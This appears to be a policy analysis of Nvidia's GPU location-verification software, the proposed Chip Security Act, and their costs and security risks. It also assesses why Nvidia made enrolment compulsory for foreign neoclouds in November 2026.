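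Hoefer raised a more practical objection, warning that chips sending out their location could reveal sensitive sites. Delay-based checks are too coarse to identify a building, but other data that chips send may reveal more. The CAIS Action Fund cites the large amount of temperature and power data that chips already transmit as evidence that location reporting is feasible. The same data could show an outsider how many GPUs a customer runs and when it starts a large job, which would be valuable to a competitor or an intelligence agency.

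### The objection to workload verification

The Chip Security Act partly supports Flynn's complaint about "workload verification methods". According to an unofficial copy on congress.wiki, the version introduced in the House would have had the Commerce Secretary assess the feasibility, reliability and effectiveness of such methods, which is far short of ordering their use. But the Secretary would also have had to look for further mechanisms that could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate, and to develop requirements for adding any that were found. A buyer planning a data centre that will run for five years or more could reasonably worry about what those requirements would be.

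The text left open what a chip would have to reveal. A chip could report only whether a cluster had exceeded an agreed amount of computing, or describe the jobs in detail. A customer who objected to the detailed description could still accept the limited report. Chipmakers that want to offer usage attestation voluntarily would therefore do better to start with a narrow report that the customer controls, because they could sell it without first persuading foreign buyers to trust the US government.

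### Whether buyers can go elsewhere

ITI's prediction that Chinese firms would advertise "tracking-free" chips matters commercially only if customers can buy enough of them and are willing to use them. In its September 2025 letter, ITI wrote of "strong indications" that the bill would have this effect, but named no customer. ITI also called China's chips and AI models together a viable alternative to American technology, citing China's plan to triple production and a Chinese executive who expected supply problems to end soon.

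Even so, ITI described the American chips as faster. High black-market prices for Nvidia servers also suggest that Chinese chips weren't meeting demand in China in mid-2026, although buyers may have preferred Nvidia partly because their software already ran on it. Chinese manufacturers could still export chips to win political influence. A foreign buyer would then have to consider BIS's warning about certain Huawei Ascend models.

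Chinese chips may not be the only alternative. CSIS predicted that chipmakers in Europe and Israel could present themselves as politically neutral, and that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe might turn to them, even though their chips might not be technically better. AMD could also attract customers who dislike Nvidia's terms, as long as it doesn't adopt the same ones. But AMD sells under the same American export rules, so switching to it would do little for buyers whose main objection is to the US government.

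Neoclouds have particularly little room to refuse monitoring software, since a company that depends on its chip supplier for money as well as chips is unlikely to fight that supplier. *Huang* (Dina, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia has put more than $170 billion at risk for neoclouds and was in talks to support Firmus after its stock market listing failed.

Some neoclouds apparently have to disclose much more than their location. Nvidia now wants a list of their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any GPUs, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which also relays a report by The Information. Nvidia can take the chips back if the data centre falls behind schedule. The company declined to comment and has not published the terms. If the report is right, neoclouds already give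 their supplier commercially sensitive information, so disclosing which country their chips are in would add little.

They are doing so while chips are scarce, though, and buyers who accept a condition now may switch suppliers when they can. Even Rudometkin, who would accept Fleet Intelligence in return for approvals, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" and that their effect on business was still to be determined. He sells servers, and his customers in Malaysia may feel differently about being monitored.

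The case against reporting features would be much stronger with an example of a buyer outside China that turned down American chips because of tracking. ITI's letter and Flynn's article contain only predictions about such buyers, and CSIS's early example is the H20 in China.

### How many refusals a chipmaker could afford

Refusals would reduce what a chipmaker gains from easier licences. If a share r of the buyers would refuse chips with a location check, adopting it to win licences pays when:

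p1 × N × (1 − r) × (m − c) − F > p0 × N × m

The other symbols mean the same as in the licence formula. The table uses the same invented figures, including a 50% chance of approval without the check.

| Chance of approval with the check | Share of buyers the chipmaker can afford to lose |
|---|---|
| 53% | Less than 1% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 75% | 30% |

A modest improvement in approvals can make up for a fair number of refusals by buyers. If chips were scarce, the chipmaker could absorb even more refusals, because it could sell the refused chips to someone else.

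Buyers that don't need a licence have little reason to welcome monitoring. The November rule didn't extend the licence requirement to France, so accepting monitoring doesn't make approval easier for a French neocloud that doesn't serve Chinese companies. If that neocloud buys fewer GPUs because of the monitoring, Nvidia loses sales. Nvidia still applies the condition to all neoclouds outside the United States. It may think that smugglers would otherwise move to the countries it left out, or that Congress would be less impressed by a partial measure.

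### What would reassure a buyer

Buyers will probably worry first about who can see the data. 林 (2026), in *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置*, cites TechCrunch's description of a tool that doesn't itself send data to Nvidia, but formats a chip's identity and location so the customer can submit them for an audit. In May 2026, Nvidia itself gave a clearer and less reassuring description, in which the agent sends telemetry to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. Customers may still decide what to show BIS, but Nvidia operates the system holding the data. According to 林, Huang also told senators that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the US government.

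Nvidia could reduce this concern by publishing limits on what data it keeps and who it shares the data with. It could also let an independent company in the buyer's country run the location check and report only whether each GPU is in a permitted region. BIS would then have to decide whether to trust that company. An arrangement that fully satisfies a cautious buyer may give BIS too little evidence to approve a licence.

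Because the code of Nvidia's agent is open, customers can read it and have the agent write sample output to their own machines to see what it would send. The open code doesn't include the firmware inside the GPU or the software on Nvidia's servers, so customers can't use it to check what happens to the data after it arrives. An independent audit of the servers could provide some of that information.

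Remote disabling probably matters more to buyers than location checks or usage attestation. A customer usually has time to respond to a report, but a shutdown could stop a hospital's or bank's computers immediately, and the only remedy might be to appeal to a foreign company or government. Without a kill switch, Nvidia can still put pressure on customers by withholding new chips, but machines already running would continue to work.

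If Nvidia alone requires Fleet Intelligence, customers who object can buy from AMD. If all American chipmakers require something similar, those customers can only switch to foreign rivals. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to want its American competitors to adopt the same checks, and possibly to accept a law that covers them all. ITI's worry about Chinese rivals would remain, but it would be less pressing if China put tracking into its own exported chips.

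### How the new requirement could settle the question

Nvidia's condition for neoclouds will produce better evidence than the trade associations' forecasts, but it has no start date yet. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) notes that Nvidia also didn't explain whether customers must add the software to GPUs they already own.

Once it takes effect, orders from Europe would be better evidence than orders from Malaysia, because Malaysian buyers may accept the software in the hope that it will help with licences, while most European buyers have no such reason. If European neoclouds keep buying Nvidia chips at the same rate as their American competitors, who are exempt, the fear of losing customers was exaggerated. If they shift orders to AMD or foreign suppliers and name monitoring as the reason, ITI will have the example it lacks. Public tenders that exclude chips with reporting features would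 be even clearer evidence, because governments would have to put the objection in writing.

Enrolment in Fleet Intelligence among American neoclouds would measure demand for its features, because Nvidia doesn't require these companies to use it. If most of them install it and use the integrity and location checks as well as the health alerts, they evidently find it useful. Sales of confidential computing could show what customers will pay for similar proof, if cloud companies charge separately for it and publish the figures.

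A neocloud that needs Nvidia's chips this year will probably install whatever software Nvidia asks for. Leaving that software running once GPUs are plentiful and other suppliers can meet its needs would be much better evidence that the neocloud trusts the system.

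## Engineering costs and security risks

A neocloud can run Nvidia's monitoring software at almost no cost. The chipmaker bears most of the cost, since it has to write the software, run the servers that time the chips' replies, and answer to customers if someone breaks into the system. The cheapest way to add a location check is a software agent that uses functions already in the chip. Changing the firmware takes more work, and designing new circuitry for a later generation takes years.

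### A software agent on existing chips

Nvidia can add an agent cheaply because it has already built the hard parts for confidential computing. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of that technology, a GPU signs its reports with a key derived from a secret fused into its hardware and from measurements of its firmware. A location check can reuse this key but still needs landmark servers, software to time the replies and people to investigate odd results.

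IAPS estimated in 2024 that a pure-software check would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It assumed at most several dozen landmark servers, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures extremely tentative. At those rates, fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years.

Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher figure for the servers, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million for firmware. They credit both figures to the 2024 report, although its own total is far lower. Transformer reports that IAPS estimated 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the same range. The higher estimate therefore assumes more servers and a higher price per server.

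More servers allow greater precision. An unsigned design document that builds on the IAPS report cites research that located machines to within 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, and similar results using 450 in the United States. The document suggests renting the servers from cloud companies, as the engineers behind the H100 prototype did.

The higher estimate comes to between $25 and $125 per GPU each year across the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covered in late 2026, or a tenth of that across a million GPUs. Over four years, the servers and firmware would cost between $11 million and $51 million. The top of that range is close to the $50 million fixed cost in the invented licence example. At $11 million, with no extra cost per chip, the check would pay for itself if it raised the chance of approval by about half a percentage point.

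These estimates cover servers and development but not the staff who follow up alerts. Suppose a chipmaker monitors 10 million GPUs in eight-GPU servers, 1% of the servers are silent, and each silent server takes an hour a month to investigate. The chipmaker would need about 78 full-time investigators. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $16 million a year, more than the highest estimate for the landmarks.

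Estimates of development time vary widely too. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated delay-based tracking highly feasible but estimated that it would take two to four years to develop. Nvidia moved faster. By December 2025 it had been showing its software privately for some months, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, and a year later Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Two to four years may still be right for a system that rival states could rely on in a treaty.

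According to the design document, customers will also need to adjust their networks so that landmarks can reach the chips, because firewalls usually block messages from unknown servers.

### A firmware change

The agent runs on a server's main processor (CPU), which the customer controls. Most GPUs can't communicate with a landmark directly, so the CPU has to relay messages between them. According to the design document, the CPU should only pass on the GPU's signed answers and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials. New firmware could give the GPU a dedicated way to answer location challenges, which would reduce the CPU's role and might shorten the reply time.

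James Petrie, a security specialist at the Future of Life Institute who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the firmware update would be "that much work" for Nvidia. IAPS has estimated that it could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. The update would need the same number of landmark servers as an agent. Firmware adds nothing to the cost of manufacturing a chip, but operators may have to take machines offline to install it. An hour of downtime for 10,000 GPUs that each rent for $3 an hour would cost $30,000.

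A chip's owner could undo a firmware update by reinstalling an older version, if the chip allows it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough and new chips might be necessary. A landmark could reject replies signed under old firmware, so the chip would appear not to be responding. The greater danger is that the old version has a flaw that lets someone misuse the signing key.

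### New circuitry

Some protections require changes to the chip itself, because firmware can't make a key physically harder to extract or provide a trustworthy clock if the chip lacks one. Engineers have to design the new circuit, simulate it with the rest of the chip and wait for the factory to produce samples. If they find a serious mistake in the samples, they may have to repeat much of the process, whereas a software team can issue a patch.

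Transformer estimates that major architectural changes take two to three years. A feature that a chipmaker approved in January 2027 would therefore reach customers in 2029 or 2030, and data centres would keep using older chips for years afterwards. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports mandatory checks, accepts that tamper-proof location hardware would probably need significant additional research.

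The closest published estimate of the cost per chip is for a much cheaper product. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon described a 2020 study of location tracking. Tracking would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, partly because Infineon would have had to program and test the parts in secure rooms with higher rates and minimum quantities. The company instead used a key installed at the factory, which proves where a chip came from but not where it is now.

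An extra $3 would barely affect the price of a data-centre GPU. Delaying the product would cost far more. If a chip generation brings in $10 billion a month (an invented figure) and a one-month delay leads customers to cancel 1% of a month's orders, the chipmaker loses $100 million in sales, about twice the highest four-year cost estimate for a software check.

### Effect on speed

A delay-based check only requires the chip to sign short messages, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's objection that security mechanisms would slow chips down is weak in this case. IAPS points out that Nvidia's GPUs already contain small processors that can do cryptographic work. Even if a check occupied an entire GPU for one second a day, it would use about 0.001% of the GPU's time.

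Full confidential computing requires much more work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same system. If a chipmaker offered location checks only with this mode switched on, customers who didn't otherwise want encryption would take on that extra work too.

Usage attestation may also need confidential mode. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for proving properties of large AI models, relies on an H100 in that mode and on protected memory in an Intel processor. A chipmaker that sold such proofs as a routine feature would have to justify any slowdown to customers who care mainly about speed.

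### Keys and code as liabilities

A reporting channel needs software that listens for requests and keys that sign the answers, and attackers can target both. A thief with one GPU's key could impersonate that GPU, but someone with a key that signs certificates for many GPUs could create convincing identities for fake ones. Location reports and confidential computing would then be unreliable for anyone relying on that key. If Nvidia revoked the compromised certificate, honest customers' GPUs would also fail attestation until Nvidia gave them new credentials.

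Even a small risk of key theft can be expensive. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of a theft that forces a chipmaker to compensate the owners of 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 per GPU, the expected cost is $3 million a year, similar to the lower estimate for running the landmarks. The keys already exist, so only the additional risk created by a location check counts toward its cost.

Some of that additional risk comes from giving new people a reason to attack. A cloud company that attracts customers by offering confidential computing has little to gain from extracting its own GPUs' keys. But a smuggler could use an extracted key to have a machine in Malaysia respond to location checks in place of a GPU in China, and the response times would be consistent with a GPU in Malaysia. The server that collects the reports is also a target because it holds location and performance data from many customers.

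Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security company, told Semiconductor Engineering that when a chip works out its own location by measuring its distance from servers, someone running a private data centre could imitate those servers. The chip therefore has to verify the servers' identity, just as they verify the chip's.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

The most relevant research is *TEE.fail*, which computer scientists at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025. They attacked the protected areas that Intel and AMD build into server processors for confidential computing, and extracted the keys that sign the processors' attestations. The attack needs physical access to the server and parts costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on machines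 with an older type of memory.

The researchers also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the protected area of the CPU. They could run AI work without the promised protection while the attestation still made it look secure. A location check that depended on the CPU to handle the exchange could be similarly vulnerable. One that relied only on a signature made inside the GPU would be safer, because the stolen keys came from the CPUs.

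The processor makers did not promise a fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained that such physical attacks are outside the scope of the company's protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigation, for the same reason. Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reported that Nvidia's assurances also exclude physical attacks. This limit is defensible for a product that protects customers from hackers and dishonest administrators, but a smuggler has physical access to the machine and could attempt these attacks.

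In 2026, University of Toronto researchers found a weakness in Nvidia's software and graphics memory. Their attack, GPUBreach, took over a test workstation in under 20 seconds, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. It is a Rowhammer attack, which disturbs stored data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. Nvidia said it might update its security advice on such attacks, according to Heise's *GPUBreach*. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward, a sign that it considered the danger modest.

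GPUBreach doesn't forge attestation signatures, but a monitoring agent depends on the same drivers and operating system. An intruder who controlled the server could therefore stop the agent's reports or change any readings that the GPU hadn't signed.

### Reporting and remote disabling

An attack on a reporting feature may compromise customers' privacy and send the chipmaker false locations. Someone who gains control of a remote disabling feature may be able to shut down customers' machines. A three-day shutdown of 100,000 GPUs that each rent for $3 an hour would cost about $22 million in rent alone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says people could die if the chips support health care or critical infrastructure that has no backup.

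Disabling chips that fail a check also makes ordinary errors much more serious. If a strict delay test often fails to clear nearby chips, a reporting system creates unnecessary enquiries, but a system that shut down every chip it couldn't clear would stop thousands of honest customers' machines, even with no attacker involved. The design document therefore recommends thorough testing before anyone uses failed checks to slow or deactivate chips, and says this may require tamper-resistant hardware.

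Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", while the power to shut down chips could create new vulnerabilities. He is right that shutdown powers carry the larger risk, but reporting still adds some, because Nvidia has to maintain an agent and protect the data it collects. The Center warns most strongly about possible future requirements. The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have had officials study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, although the CAIS Action Fund notes that the bill has a clause against requiring a kill switch.

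### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

SIA used this phrase in March 2026 to describe the on-chip mechanisms in the bill. Cloud companies already measured distance by delay to check where customers' data was stored. GeoComply says its technology is on more than 200 million devices, but most of these are probably phones and computers. Those can use satellite or Wi-Fi signals, so the number is weak evidence about GPUs in a data centre.

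The criticism that the technology is untested has held up better. Fleet Intelligence has shown that operators can install an agent on many thousands of GPUs, but Nvidia hasn't published how often the location check is wrong or whether it has ever found a diverted chip. In a letter to a House committee, CCIA and other industry groups, including SIA, asked lawmakers to have NIST, the government's standards agency, evaluate the technology with the industry before requiring it. That request is reasonable for a check that could lead to an exporter losing its licence. A free reporting tool needs less proof, because Nvidia can correct an error without penalising anyone.

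"Potentially infeasible" was wrong for a rough software check, which Nvidia had already announced, but it is still fair for hardware that could withstand a determined state. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the bill is a poor guide to what these mechanisms would cost, because CBO (2026) did not count conditions attached to export licences as mandates on business. The only mandate it counted was the duty of companies without licences to answer the Commerce Department's questions.

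### Offline data centres and older chips

A data centre that is cut off from outside networks can't respond to signals from a landmark server. The Chip Security Act would let the data centre's owner use on-site audits instead, or rely on certification by an American company that controls the chips. In the inspection Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner first sends the inspectors an inventory and a floor plan. The inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers, photograph the equipment and file a report. They should also confirm that the machines work, since smugglers have used dummy machines.

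Inspectors can detect missing GPUs by checking a fairly small random sample. If 5% of a site's GPUs are missing, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same chance. They could have each sampled GPU sign a fresh random number, which is harder to fake than a sticker and doesn't require an internet connection. If a visit costs $20,000 (an invented figure), the cost per GPU is $2 at a site with 10,000 GPUs and $400 at a site with 50.

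Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen GPUs to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty parts, and in one study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. But an owner that keeps its machines offline for secrecy may refuse to send out a GPU that has handled sensitive data.

Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although the H100 prototype showed that a delay check can work on the older Hopper generation. Nvidia may think the remaining Hopper customers don't justify the work, or it may share the doubts about the H100's firmware protection. Site inspections work on any generation because they don't need new software on the chip.

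Maarten Bron of Keysight, a testing company, told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the security data from a discarded processor could in theory give another processor the same identity. A chipmaker can prevent this by revoking the certificates of scrapped GPUs, if the owners report scrapping them.

### Good enough for business, or for a state-backed smuggler

IAPS distinguishes opponents by how much they would spend and how much they fear being caught. An American technology company would spend little and greatly fear being caught, so basic security is enough. A shell company would spend more but still want to stay hidden. A hostile state would spend heavily and might not care who knew. IAPS thinks delay checks would probably deter the shell company, and would raise a state's costs and occasionally expose it.

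A chipmaker has a business reason to build only what its customers will pay for. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that confidential computing is critical to cloud services. Its customers, however, mainly need protection from a cloud provider that has a reputation to lose. *PAL\*M* excludes attacks that only stop the system from working, which is sensible for a customer who can switch providers. But a smuggler can both open the machine and refuse to respond to location or usage checks.

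The profits from smuggling would pay for serious attacks on the checks. By June 2026, a server with B300 chips sold in China for about $500,000 more than in the United States, or roughly $60,000 more for each of its eight GPUs. A smuggler could spend $10,000 per GPU on defeating a check and still make a large profit. For now, not enrolling is cheaper than defeating the check. If nearly all honest owners enrolled, unenrolled chips would attract attention and forging answers would become worthwhile. A check that is strong enough when 100,000 GPUs are enrolled may therefore be too weak when 10 million are.

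There is some commercial demand for stronger protection. An AI developer that runs a valuable model on rented machines abroad has the same reason as BIS to worry about the owner's physical access to them. If enough developers refused to rent GPUs without protection against physical attacks, chipmakers could recover the cost of better hardware from them. The responses of Intel and AMD to *TEE.fail* suggest that demand hadn't reached that level by late 2025. Unless it does, a government that wants protection against other states will probably have to pay for it or make it a condition of export.

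### Tests that would settle the dispute

Nvidia could settle much of the uncertainty about costs by publishing what it spends on Fleet Intelligence and how often the location check gives a wrong result for an honest customer. It should calculate that error rate per data centre, not per GPU, because GPUs in one building share a network connection and tend to fail together. If the check made no errors at 300 independent sites, Nvidia could be about 95% confident that the error rate for such sites was below 1%.

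An independent attack would show more about how secure the location check is. Nvidia or NIST could give a team 100 enrolled GPUs, $1 million and a year to make them appear to be in another country. If the team succeeded for much less than $60,000 per GPU, smugglers could afford to do the same. If it failed, BIS would have more reason to rely on the check against commercial smugglers, though not against a state with a far larger budget. If a chipmaker extended its security promises to cover physical attacks, that would be the clearest sign that it expected customers to pay for that protection.

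## Nvidia's change of course and the threat of a law

In November 2026, Nvidia said it would make its location check compulsory for some customers. No law required this, but Congress had been considering one for 18 months. Companies sometimes restrict themselves because they expect a legislature to impose harsher limits otherwise, and researchers have studied when this works.

### Acting first to avoid a law

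Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. People who want a law have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby, all of which costs them something. Companies can make a campaign not worth the trouble by fixing part of the problem first. In a simplified version of the argument, campaigners value a law at W, and the companies' voluntary measures already give them V of that value. Finishing the campaign would cost them K. They carry on if:

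W − V > K

If the law is worth 10 units to the campaigners and the campaign costs them 4 (invented figures), voluntary measures worth 6 are enough to end the campaign.

The three economists tested the idea on toxic chemical releases in American states. They took higher membership in conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases faster in states with higher membership. People in those states may also have cared more about pollution as customers and employees, so the threat may not fully explain the cuts.

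Campaigners can't recover what they have already spent, so K shrinks as a bill advances. Once they have spent 3 of the 4 units, only 1 remains, and companies would have to offer measures worth 9 to get them to stop. A company that waits until a bill is nearly law therefore has to offer almost everything the law would have required.

Voluntary measures also have to change what companies do. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examines Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989, five years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow safety and environmental codes, but the association did not punish those that ignored them, so a company could join for its reputation and carry on as before. Members reduced their pollution no faster than other chemical companies,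 and apparently more slowly.

Nvidia is better placed than that association to make a voluntary scheme work. It sells most of the chips in question, so it would get most of the benefit of avoiding a law, and it can refuse to supply customers that break its rules.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The *Chip Security Act*'s requirements became much looser after its introduction in May 2025. The first House text, by Huizenga, would have required location verification on every advanced chip before export. The amendment he offered to the House defence bill in June 2026 gave the Commerce Department and exporters far more choice.

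| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| What exported chips need | Location verification | Any approved way to check that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden country |
| Exporter's duty to report diversion | Required | Left to the Commerce Secretary |
| "Workload verification methods" | The Secretary must study them | No longer listed |
| Extra mechanisms found appropriate later | The Secretary must require them | The Secretary may require them |
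| Location checks that need new hardware | Not ruled out | The bill does not direct the Secretary to require them |
| Waiver to protect American competitiveness | None | Available |

The June text lists three ways to check on exported chips and lets the Secretary approve others:

- Inspection: someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the customer's approved site.
- Company attestation: an American company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, periodically confirms that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also show that it securely controls their operation, repair and disposal.
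- Signals from the chip: the chip answers a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware.

The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies. Amazon or Microsoft could probably use company attestation for their own data centres abroad. Fleet Intelligence might count as the third method if the Secretary trusted Nvidia's servers.

The bill would go beyond Fleet Intelligence by letting the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply that information. Nvidia needs such a record to trace a GPU that isn't reporting and was sold through several intermediaries.

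The bill's wording also weakened between March and June 2026. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the version a House committee passed in March required checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only to the extent that the Secretary recommends them, so the Secretary could weaken the requirement by recommending little. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which would give smugglers time to prepare, and suspects that lobbying by the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines.

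Huizenga acknowledged that the bill had benefited from industry feedback but did not say which changes came from it. The waiver addresses one of the industry's main complaints, that Chinese firms would sell chips without tracking. If those firms sold enough of these chips, the Secretary could suspend the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

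### December 2025: an optional tool

Nvidia had been demonstrating its location software privately for months when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The Standard, which carried the story, said the feature could address demands from the White House and both parties in Congress. Prosecutors had brought cases against smuggling rings that allegedly tried to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China.

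Nvidia wanted several things from Washington that month. Jensen Huang met President Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, while technology executives were seeking permission for limited chip sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia was also lobbying to keep the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, out of that year's defence bill. The act was left out, and Trump agreed to allow exports of the H200 to China.

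The Chip Security Act was less pressing, because no committee had yet voted on it. The tool therefore looks as much like a way to keep the White House's goodwill as an attempt to stop the bill. Trump announced his H200 decision before the public learned of the tool, so public news of the tool can't have prompted it. Officials may have seen the software earlier, but Reuters didn't report who attended the demonstrations.

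An optional tool also suited Nvidia's position in China, where the company had denied in August that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Nvidia could offer something to Washington while telling Chinese customers that they could decline the tool.

Nvidia may have hoped the tool would weaken support for the bill, but Dorsey, of the Heritage Foundation, cited the opt-in service in May 2026 as a reason to make it compulsory. A voluntary measure gives campaigners part of what they want, but it can also make the rest of their campaign easier by showing that a law would be practical. The formula above leaves out this effect.

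### March to July 2026: the bill advances

The pressure grew in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three men over the diversion of Super Micro servers. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks had asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's comments on smuggling had influenced the decision to let Nvidia export chips to China.

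On March 26, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act and sent it to the full House (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). *Tech* (2026), a news item republished in July by Senator Jim Banks's office, describes "significant bipartisan support" in the committee for this and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would limit chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

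Nvidia did not make its tool compulsory in response. In May it was still promoting Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to look after their GPUs. In June, Huang declined to testify before the Senate Banking Committee and offered senators a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. In a statement published by the committee, Warren complained that Huang had found time for a private dinner with Republican senators.

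By mid-July, Senate leaders planned to add all three bills to the annual defence bill. Technology companies opposed them, and the White House had not taken a public position. Senate Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of the Iran war and its cost, so the bill's prospects were uncertain. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China's government had condemned the plan. Nvidia still had not changed its terms in a way that would please Congress and annoy Beijing.

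Nvidia may have seen lobbying as the better investment. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million fighting his bill, and the GAIN AI Act had been left out of the 2025 defence bill. An effective anti-smuggling requirement could cost far more. By Epoch AI's median estimate, stopping half of all smuggling would cost Nvidia about 1.5% of its sales, or $3 billion a year on annual sales of $200 billion. The loss would be much smaller if other buyers were waiting for the chips, but probably still more than $5 million.

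The bill advanced from March to July, but Nvidia left its tool optional. This suggests that the threat of a law was not enough to change the company's behaviour. Either Nvidia still expected to defeat or weaken the bill, or it needed a more immediate reason to act.

### November 2026: enrolment becomes compulsory

Several more immediate reasons emerged in November. Early that month, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to be official partners. BIS's new licence rule for four Southeast Asian countries took effect on November 19. Press reports about Megaspeed continued to raise questions about Nvidia's customers. Huang also resigned in mid-November, and Nvidia's board had reinstated him by November 23.

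Lawmakers from both parties criticised Huang's return, and several said it made tighter controls on chip exports more urgent, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing anti-Nvidia sentiment among Republicans as well as Democrats. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, had told Huang to appear on December 3 and threatened subpoenas, according to Washington Examiner's *Sen. Tim Scott calls on Lutnick and Huang to testify*. In June, Huang had been able to decline Warren's invitation and offer a tour instead.

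Bill Foster's account of his private discussions with Nvidia also became public that month. He gave his interview to MIT Technology Review on November 12, which was 18 days before Nvidia announced the requirement. According to Newsroom America, the magazine thought Nvidia had gone further in private, by acknowledging that tracking was possible, than in any of its public statements.

When Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this", they could have meant inspections and company attestations, which the bill also accepted and nobody considered technically impossible. That would make Foster's account less damning. If they meant signals from the chip, the remark would mean that Nvidia knew how to meet the strictest option while its trade association was calling such mechanisms "potentially infeasible". Fleet Intelligence makes that reading plausible, at least for a rough check.

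On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. It also said it would apply BIS's rule on remote access to chips worldwide and that it supported writing the rule into law. Its support for "first and best access" for American and allied customers came close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

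The announcement came the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang. If Nvidia had picked a working day at random from the last three months of the year, the chance of picking that one would have been about one in 64. The hearings therefore almost certainly influenced the date, but Nvidia could have decided on the policy earlier and published it when it would be most useful.

The terms of the requirement say more about why Nvidia adopted it.

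| Possible motive | What Nvidia would probably have required | What it announced |
|---|---|---|
| Winning licences | Enrolment by buyers that need a licence | Enrolment also by neoclouds in places such as France, where most don't need one |
| Reducing smuggling | Enrolment by every little-known buyer, with a deadline and a penalty | Enrolment by neoclouds only, with no deadline or published penalty |
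| Serving customers | Nothing, since customers could choose for themselves | Compulsory enrolment |
| Satisfying Washington | A visible requirement that spares American companies | A requirement for non-US neoclouds, announced the day before Huang faced Congress |

The motive of satisfying Washington best fits Nvidia's change of course, although the other motives may have contributed. The earlier requirement for cloud partners in Southeast Asia fits the licence motive better, because buyers there were about to need licences. Liability probably also played a part, since Nvidia's board had created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and directors worried about shareholder suits have good reason to do that.

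In hindsight, almost anything a company does before a hearing can look like an attempt to please lawmakers. The November case is more convincing evidence of a political motive because Nvidia had the same tool in March, when the bill was advancing, and left it optional.

Nvidia also had less to lose in China by then. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the company had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the latest quarter, so it had some reason to avoid offending Beijing. But it no longer seemed to be counting on a recovery.

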